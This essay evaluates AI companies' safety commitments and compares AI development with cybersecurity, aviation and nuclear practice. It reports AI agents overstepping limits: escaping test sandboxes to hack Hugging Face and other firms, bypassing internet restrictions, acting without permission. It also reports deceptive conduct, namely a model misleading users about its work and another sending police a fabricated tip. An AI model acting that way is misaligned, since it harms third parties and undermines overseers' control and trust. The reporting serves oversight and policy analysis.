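1. What exactly did the company promise?
2. What event triggers the promise?
3. Who decides whether that event has happened?
4. What does keeping the promise cost?
5. Can an outsider check?

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to one team but never gave a schedule, which made the pledge hard to check. Many promises also let the company run its own tests and interpret the results. Those results are rarely clear-cut, so the company can often decide, without lying, that they don't trigger the safeguards it promised. A company that keeps an easy promise, such as one to publish its system prompts, shows little about its priorities. Holding back a finished model shows more, because the company may lose its lead.

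### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most demanding promises AI companies have made are pause commitments, in which they agree to stop training or releasing models if safeguards fall short. The best known was in the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 covered models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, and required much stronger protection against misuse and theft.

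Anthropic promised to test for level 3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective training compute, and at least every three months. If a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop training more powerful models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

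This promise had a fairly clear trigger and a high cost, but it did badly on the third and fifth questions. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. The 2023 version also allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

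Anthropic did keep part of the promise. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It never had to make the promised pause, since the safeguards were ready in time.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now commits to publishing roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, and it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its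 ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Nobody knows the quantities this argument depends on, but a made-up example shows how they combine. Suppose three rivals each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that Anthropic, by staying at the frontier, cuts each of those chances by a tenth through research they adopt or practices they copy. That removes about 0.3 percentage points of risk. Carrying on then makes the world safer only if Anthropic's own models add less than 0.3 points, which means they must be less than a third as risky as a rival's. If Anthropic's presence also makes the others move faster, its models would have to be safer still. Kaplan's reasoning can be right, but only if Anthropic is both influential and much safer than its competitors.

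Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, who now works at Anthropic, argued for the change on different grounds. He thinks specific commitments were a mistake and companies should set ambitious goals instead. He had supported such commitments before he joined the company, but says he never expected companies to stop voluntarily. He hoped they would try out safety practices, that a consensus would form around the ones that worked, and that governments would then turn these into law. On this view, a commitment can serve its purpose without being ironclad. His earlier writing only partly supports this account. It presents regulation as the goal, but it also describes companies as promising to delay development if their safeguards weren't ready.

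Some of what Karnofsky hoped for happened. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits the policy with pushing Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California and New York later put the idea into law. But the policy didn't produce agreement about how dangerous particular models are, especially in biology, and governments moved slowly.

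Mowshowitz's main complaint is that people had relied on the promise. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking its word, but argues that the change still made trust and coordination harder, between companies and between companies and governments. If the company best known for caution won't bind itself, its rivals have little reason to. Other critics point out that the new policy relies on Anthropic making a strong argument that its models are safe, and that Anthropic will also judge whether the argument is strong. A government could decide instead, but that would give officials a veto they could use for other purposes.

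Karnofsky may be right that a rigid pause would have been bad policy in 2026, but that does not excuse a company for having benefited from the promise while recruiting staff and reassuring lawmakers. The February change is also a good reason to discount similar promises from other companies, since Anthropic dropped its own as competition made keeping it more likely to hurt the company.

### Similar escape clauses at other companies

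OpenAI had already loosened its policy in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whether the company adopts its own protocols depends partly on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

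In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached "critical" risk, meaning that the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. The promise might not apply if a competitor's model could already do the same damage, because Meta's would not be unique.

All four companies have therefore made their caution depend on what their competitors do. If each waits for the others, a single careless developer could release all of them from their promises. Kaplan and Karnofsky could reply that this is why they want laws that bind everyone.

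### Pauses that no promise required

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune, after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company used the time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs AI agents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before its assignment ended. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

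Anthropic's pause suggests that a company may pause even without a commitment to do so. But the company's 2023 commitment was to stop training before a model became dangerous without matching safeguards, whereas the summer pauses came after something had gone wrong. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's pause only when the company disclosed it in early September, so they could not have checked it at the time.

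### September: two essays' worth of promises begins with one

Amodei proposed something broader on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other is the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

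He also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He argued that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so slowing down to study their misbehavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he said, show plenty of behavior worth studying, and an extra year or two before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

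His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and finally governments would seek a deal that included China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government support, partly because an agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal.

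On the fifth question, this promise is stronger than the old pause commitment. Evaluators inside the company can see training runs and processes as well as finished models, and they are supposed to report incidents and check whether the company keeps its other commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", which contains no promise to check. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to keep China out of AI governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

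The companies let evaluators in, but with less access than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calls the commitment excellent but finds that the companies have not fully kept it because they want to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic also removed the most informative evidence from the published version of METR's October study of the company. The two cases suggest that outsiders may see a good deal but be allowed to publish little of it.

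### OpenAI's two decisions in late September

OpenAI soon had a chance to act on its chief executive's words. Late in September an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The agent did little harm, so OpenAI acted on a warning sign without waiting for a disaster.

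Days later the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports details that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal in an interview. The model wrote better than its predecessor and was less likely to give up on hard tasks. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes carried on without asking, even using outside tools when that could be risky. OpenAI treated this as separate from the training pause.

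OpenAI gave up a planned launch by withholding the model, but it hopes to reuse the underlying base model, so it probably did not lose most of its investment. A company that cared only about customers might also have held the model back, because a model that lies about its work is a bad product. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue agents for the same week. The decision is still better evidence than a new policy document, because OpenAI applied a standard to a nearly finished model and withheld the model when it failed.

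### Amodei's November measures

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. But he wants the industry to slow down for what he calls the most treacherous stretch of the journey.

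The essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the overall pace. Under it, regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its sale. Anthropic then took some first steps of its own.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WSOC-TV, it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Mathur reports that the 100 or more employees now moving to safety and security work include some senior technical leaders, and that the staff who moved earlier came mainly from the teams that train and run the models. The number now moving is close to the 119 safety staff whom Glass.ai found at the whole company in March, though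 the two numbers use different definitions. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

The waiting period is the newest idea. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Staff may use the model for security, alignment and safety work as soon as the company clears it for internal use.

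| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment (2023, dropped 2026) | Models outgrow the safeguards for their level | Anthropic | Standing still while rivals carry on | The policy and published test results |
| Embedded evaluators (September) | None, access is ongoing | Anthropic sets the access | Exposing trade secrets | Whatever the evaluators may publish |
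| Delay of at least six weeks (November) | Already in force | Anthropic decides in January whether to extend it | Part of its lead | The new start date, if Anthropic announces it |
| 14-day wait (November) | Each model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | Two weeks without the model's help on capabilities research | Little, without evaluators inside |

The law that Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. Amodei said the company would "experiment" with its wait and might lengthen it, which is a weaker promise than a fixed rule. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt, although techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback fit both the exempt and non-exempt categories.

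METR's time horizons, which double about every 110 days, give a rough idea of how much progress these delays hold back. If a delay of d days stopped all of a company's progress, its models' time horizons would be shorter by a factor of 2^(d/110). For six weeks the factor is 2^(42/110), or about 1.3, so without the delay the company's models could by then do tasks about 30 percent longer. The same calculation gives about 9 percent for 14 days and 46 to 76 percent for 60 to 90 days. These figures are too high for either measure, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and people can still do capabilities research during the wait. Six weeks is also far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, since about nine such delays would add up to one year.

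Outsiders also can't confirm the original schedule, which only Anthropic knew. Large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons, though nothing suggests that Anthropic invented the November date. Outsiders can watch only for the January date, and the more useful test will be whether the company extends the delay if its safety work is behind.

Model releases are even harder to check. A CNN story carried by Scripps News reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models but has kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Both could be true if the pause covers only a new generation of models. Readers would need to know which models count as new and advanced to judge whether Anthropic had kept to the pause.

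### Did it cost anything, and who gained?

If Anthropic were three months ahead of its rivals, a six-week delay would use up half of its lead. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints an autumn exchange with Nathan Calvin in which Amodei also listed the company's support for export controls and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list of evidence on the other side includes deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the February policy change. Amodei treats the first two as ordinary for a company like his. Both lists are accurate as far as anyone can tell, and a company can give up revenue in some places while racing in others.

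Investors did not seem alarmed by the essay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it came out. One day's price is poor evidence about the cost of a delay, since the whole market may have moved and buyers may have welcomed other news. But a company that expected its shares to fall sharply would have been sacrificing more than one that expected them to rise.

A second possible explanation is pressure. By September the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic had made AI safety front-page news. Experts told the Associated Press, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour before the midterm elections and their share sales. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk also draws attention away from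 harms already happening, such as the use of AI in war. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for years. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed to the paused training.

The timing fits this explanation better for September than for November. By November 30 Anthropic had already raised $81 billion, so it no longer needed to impress buyers of its new shares, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. But he was under a different pressure, because a widely reported statement against the company had appeared twelve days earlier. A safety measure adopted under pressure is still real, but it might not last once the pressure eases, which is a reason to watch whether the 14 days grow towards 60.

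The most serious suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules that would protect its position. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judges that Clark and Amodei are sincere. That may well be right, but sincere people can also propose rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that the company asking everyone to slow down is the one winning the race.

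Amodei's September essay gives this objection some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. The specific rules would have more mixed effects. Audits and evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, which helps incumbents. But a 60-day wait before a new model can help build its successor would most hurt companies where AI already does much of the research, such as Anthropic.

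A leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic circulated to a few congressional offices is better evidence than guesses about its motives. Critics said the bill would override too much state law on AI safety in exchange for weak federal rules. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a starting point, that overriding state law should be a narrow exception, and that the company would revise the text to protect the states' role. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found the reply inadequate because companies usually open negotiations by asking for what they want. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. If Anthropic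 lobbies for that version, the charge that it wants self-serving regulation will be much weaker. Outsiders can check whether it does, because bills and amendments eventually become public.

### "Not a safe AI company"

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, by the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, came out on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. It also says that the company has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

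At least 80 prominent people signed the petition at first, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who leads an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Supporters of faster AI development also signed, including Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos. Despite their different views on AI, the signatories agree that Anthropic's image is misleading, but they don't agree on what the company should do instead. A few of them also run or helped found competing AI companies.

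Some of the charges are better supported than others. Anthropic did weaken its pause commitment, but not quietly, since it announced the change and Kaplan explained it to a national magazine. The charge about racing has good support in the company's own prospectus. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the prospectus presents the way each Claude model helps build the next as a "virtuous cycle" and a possible competitive advantage. The charge about lobbying is based on the draft bill and on the Center's allegation that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York that it publicly supported. Amodei, by contrast, lists California's law among the things Anthropic backed to its own disadvantage.

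The statement also doesn't compare Anthropic with other developers, so it is little help to a reader choosing between them. Anthropic ranks first in the AI Safety Index with a C+, which is consistent with the claim that it isn't safe, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still be careless. Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, also runs the institute that publishes the index.

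Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, but Amodei in effect answers the main charge in his November essay, whether or not he meant to. He writes that the company's strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and let competition for staff and customers spread them, which he calls a race to the top. He admits that this works better when the company is in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that rivals then copy the racing as well as the safety practices, which does more harm than good if even the best practices available are inadequate.

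Amodei also writes that if Anthropic came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". This is another pause commitment, but a much looser one than the policy that the company dropped in February. It would take effect only if the people who run Anthropic decided that they couldn't build AI safely, and stopping would cost them most of the business. Amodei doesn't name a test result that would change their minds, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would notice that it was wrong.

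## Comparing AI development with cybersecurity and other dangerous industries

Checking a company against its own promises shows only whether it meets a standard it chose, which may be low. Airlines, nuclear plants and cybersecurity provide an outside standard because they have decades of experience with technology that can fail badly. Cybersecurity is the closest comparison because, like AI development, it deals with software that private companies write and change quickly. The two fields also overlap directly. In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI models had broken into real companies' computers.

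### What cybersecurity culture consists of

Security specialists cultivate a "security mindset", the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, whereas most engineers check that it works in normal use. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave a well-known example in 2008. A children's ant farm came without ants, but with a card that buyers could post to the manufacturer to get some. Schneier noticed that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address he wrote on the card. Red-teamers in AI work in much the same way, but red-teaming is one of many specialities in AI development.

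Companies also pay outsiders to attack them. The practice goes back at least to the early 1970s, when a US Air Force team broke into Multics, an operating system with unusually strong security for its time, as a test. AI developers now use outside testers such as METR and Irregular, a security company that runs hacking exercises for models. The AI Safety Index criticised developers' control over what these testers publish, but clients of security firms normally keep the reports private too. The bigger difference is that outsiders can't examine an AI model that only the company's own staff use, whereas anyone can buy a program and search it for flaws, or attack a public chatbot, without permission.

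Since 1999 a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures has given known software flaws their own numbers. An administrator can look up a number, see which versions of a program have the flaw and install the fix. The nearest counterparts in AI are registers of incidents, such as the one the OECD compiles from news reports. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) is an entry about OpenAI breaking up its Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks. Its AI-written explanation classes the event as a "hazard" because it could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so. Such a register helps researchers spot trends, but a hospital can't use it to find out which version of a model has a flaw or how to fix it.

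Cybersecurity also has customs about who should be told about a flaw and when. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes once the maker has had time to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally allows 90 days. AI companies know these customs well. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (September 2025) sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software. OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its own models almost a year later.

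Paying outsiders to report flaws has carried over fairly well from cybersecurity to AI. Netscape started a bounty for flaws in its browser in 1995. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one technique that defeats a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions, and a year later OpenAI offered $25,000 for one. But while programmers can usually remove a flaw from ordinary code, a developer who retrains a model against a jailbreak often can't be sure that a reworded version will fail.

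Security managers can also compare their budgets with a known average. IANS Research, an American security advisory firm, and the recruiter Artico Search survey security chiefs every year. In 2025 security averaged 10.9 percent of spending on information technology (IT), down from 11.9 percent the year before. The survey leaves out companies that have no security chief, so the average across all companies is probably lower. AI developers have no such benchmark. The closest figures are Glass.ai's estimate that about 3 percent of staff at four developers work on safety, and OpenAI's various 20 percent figures, which are shares of different totals.

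Spending a fixed share of the budget on safety wouldn't settle much. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson pointed out in 2001 that American banks spent less than British banks on securing cash machines, but spent it more effectively. American law made the bank prove that a customer was wrong about a disputed withdrawal, while British banks could often blame the customer and grew careless. Who pays when something goes wrong matters for AI too. Much AI safety work protects people other than the company's customers, so companies have less reason to do it well than to protect their own payroll system.

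### How long cybersecurity waited

Cybersecurity took a long time to acquire these habits. In 1970 a panel led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation warned the US Defense Department that nobody knew how to secure a computer that was open to outside users. Its report stayed classified until 1975, and the industry mostly carried on as before. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that spread by itself and disabled perhaps a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet. The American government then funded its first permanent team to coordinate responses to such attacks.

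Microsoft changed course even later, after the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through its server software in 2001. In January 2002, Bill Gates sent all staff a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. He wrote that when new features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security". The Windows division stopped adding features for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and reviewed their code. The effort seems to have helped. By Microsoft's own count, Windows Server 2003 needed 24 critical or important security bulletins in its first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000.

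The change did not last everywhere in the company. In 2014 Microsoft closed its Trustworthy Computing group and spread the work among other teams. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of the American commerce secretary and other officials at 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major breaches, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It also noted that the State Department, one of the victims, had spotted the intrusion before Microsoft did. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by telling staff in a memo to put security first, as Gates had 22 years earlier. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members.

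Someone who thinks AI safety is neglected can take this history as a warning, because a rich company with strong commercial reasons to fix the problem needed three decades and several disasters to do so, then slipped back. A sceptic can reply that the neglect was survivable. Most breaches caused only financial losses and embarrassment, companies patched their software afterwards, and the internet kept growing. That reply holds only if AI failures are also small enough to learn from.

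### Who found the rogue agents

From July to September 2026, four developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. These cases are useful for judging disclosure because we know something about who noticed each break-in and when.

Hugging Face itself found the first of these break-ins, which lasted from July 11 to 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described the intruder as an autonomous AI system but did not name the system's owner, because the company didn't know who it was. Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified itself as the owner five days after the disclosure.

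Accounts of the discovery differ. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team found the unusual activity "internally". *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the intruder and the FBI knew about the intrusion. The companies first spoke about it on or around July 20. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the story but did not name any. OpenAI's statement doesn't date the discovery, so both accounts could be true.

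There had been earlier signs. OpenAI disclosed in a late August report that one of its teams had seen models under test reach the open internet by May 26 (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). It conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May 13. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the August report described (The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*).

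OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on July 23. Within a day, Anthropic identified three break-ins, the earliest from April, all in exercises run by Irregular. It told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told the other developers involved before the end of the month.

| Developer | When it happened | Who noticed | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
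| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic, on July 24 | Anthropic, on July 30 |
| Meta | Date not announced | Irregular, which told Meta | Meta confirmed it on August 5, after a news report |
| Google | May | Irregular, which told the developers in late July | Google confirmed it on September 18, after a news report |

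Anthropic looks best in the table, but it was slow to check its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's own account, reports that staff went through 141,006 test runs and that the two victims they could reach had not noticed anything. The records had been available for up to three months, yet once the company decided to look, it found all three cases in about a day. This is stronger evidence of neglect than a low headcount, because the missing work took little time and the company already knew how to do it.

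*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's case came out through the technology news site The Information. Meta promised a full retrospective. Google waited longest. It confirmed three break-ins about seven weeks after Irregular told the developers, and only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google made sure the three victims knew. It didn't tell the public because it believed its safety measures had worked, since the model stopped once it recognised the companies as real, according to *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* (Financial Express).

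Aviation, by contrast, collects reports of near misses so that others can learn from them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The United States then set up a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, to which pilots and controllers report mistakes that didn't cause accidents. By that standard, other developers need to hear about a test in which a model broke into three companies and then stopped.

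OpenAI also chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, though officials knew about it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said that this wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour that it had reported before. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki episode doesn't clearly fit either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes.

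On September 16 OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing safety incidents, along with six cases, the earliest from October 2025. Any employee can flag an incident. Cases that are ready should be published within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complicated cases, including any like the Hugging Face break-in, have no fixed deadline. The company's own safety and alignment teams decide which cases to publish. OpenAI said that the industry had no explicit standard for such disclosures and that it hopes others will adopt one, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

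The deadlines are short compared with those in software security, but they don't help when a company fails to notice an incident. OpenAI's staff learned that their agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software, only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found out, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. In a smaller failure of the same kind, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder during a test on July 18, and the company discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The police had already flagged the message as spam, but called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

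### Does alignment need a security mindset?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks that AI developers lack a "security mindset", which he considers deeper than disclosure rules. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is an imaginary conversation between a security expert and a start-up founder who plans to add security later. The expert explains that people with ordinary paranoia think of attacks and block each one, while people with a security mindset look for a simple reason why a whole class of attacks can't work, with as few assumptions as possible.

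When storing passwords, a merely paranoid engineer encrypts the file and locks it away, but then has to protect the key. A better engineer stores only a scrambled version of each password that can't easily be turned back into the original. A stolen file is then much less useful, so the system no longer depends on keeping thieves out.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment needs the second kind of caution because a powerful AI system searches a vast number of actions for those that best achieve its goal. If the goal or the safeguards have a gap, a thorough enough search will tend to find it, even if harm isn't part of the goal. A clever optimiser therefore strains a design in the same way as a clever attacker. He also thinks that few people think this way and that managers who don't can't easily recognise those who do. If he is right, headcounts are a poor measure of neglect, because a company could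 hire hundreds of ordinary paranoids and still fail.

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, rejects the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Security is hard because a hostile person is looking for the flaw, and Pope sees no such person in AI training, which adjusts the model toward whatever its developers reward. He also argues that machine learning is too strange for lessons from other kinds of engineering to carry over. For instance, engineers can average the internal numbers of two models fine-tuned from the same original and often get a better model than either, which nobody could do with two ciphers or two rocket engines.

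The Hugging Face incident fits Yudkowsky's argument fairly well. OpenAI found no sign that its models wanted to hurt anyone. By its account, they were "hyperfocused" on solving a test and searched for it where they guessed the answers were stored. The effect on Hugging Face was still that of an attack. However, OpenAI had asked these models to hack and had weakened their tendency to refuse, so the case doesn't show how a model behaves in ordinary use. The cases OpenAI published in September are more relevant to that. In those, models that had not been given a hacking task needed a source to cite, so they uploaded files to public websites and cited them.

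Other details support Pope's view. Google's model stopped in all three cases, and so did the newest of the three Anthropic models, once the evidence showed that the target was real. A hostile intruder would have had no reason to stop. Anthropic's oldest model carried on after recognising that it had reached a real system. Its Mythos 5 model noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded again that everything was a simulation. This looks more like bad judgement than hostility, and better training might correct it. Anthropic reasonably warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

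The two arguments seem to apply to different parts of the problem. People who build the closed environment around a model should think like Yudkowsky's expert, because the model may search hard for a way out whatever its motives. Anthropic's failure was of this kind. Its prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but nobody had checked that this was true, so the model treated real companies as fictional. An engineer with a security mindset would have asked what would happen if the prompt was wrong. Pope's objection is stronger when applied to what a model will try to do, because developers shape this through training but can't control a hacker's intentions. It is weaker for models that face human attackers, who write jailbreaks and are as hostile as any in cybersecurity.

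Neither man's argument settles whether good behaviour in training carries over to situations that nobody tested. Yudkowsky expects it to fail once models become capable enough, and Pope expects it to hold up much better. The evidence from 2026 comes from models that people could still catch and correct, so it can't show which of them is right.

### Nuclear plants and airliners

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He explained why in an October essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, which Mint quotes at length. Robinson says the company's approach to safety starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wants AI companies to draw more on the safety expertise of other fields. He also wants new science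 to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and he wants it before anyone builds much more capable systems.

David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, holds up nuclear power stations and busy airports as examples for AI developers because their layers of protection and slow, careful planning keep one person's mistake from leading to disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his view that a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a single meltdown. In the WBOI interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of a tired mechanic who ticks the wrong box before a flight, which passengers survive because something else catches the error. He said OpenAI's habit of releasing products early and learning from the results had worked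 well for chatbots, but he criticized the company for keeping the habit after its models had begun to act on their own.

OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It had just done both, so the answer has some substance. But pausing after an agent has escaped fits Robinson's description of solving problems as they arise. He wrote the safety reports and did not run the test environments, so his essay is better evidence about the company's attitudes than about its engineering.

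Redundancy also works less well for AI than the comparison with airports suggests. Suppose a dangerous action can get through only if three safeguards fail, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

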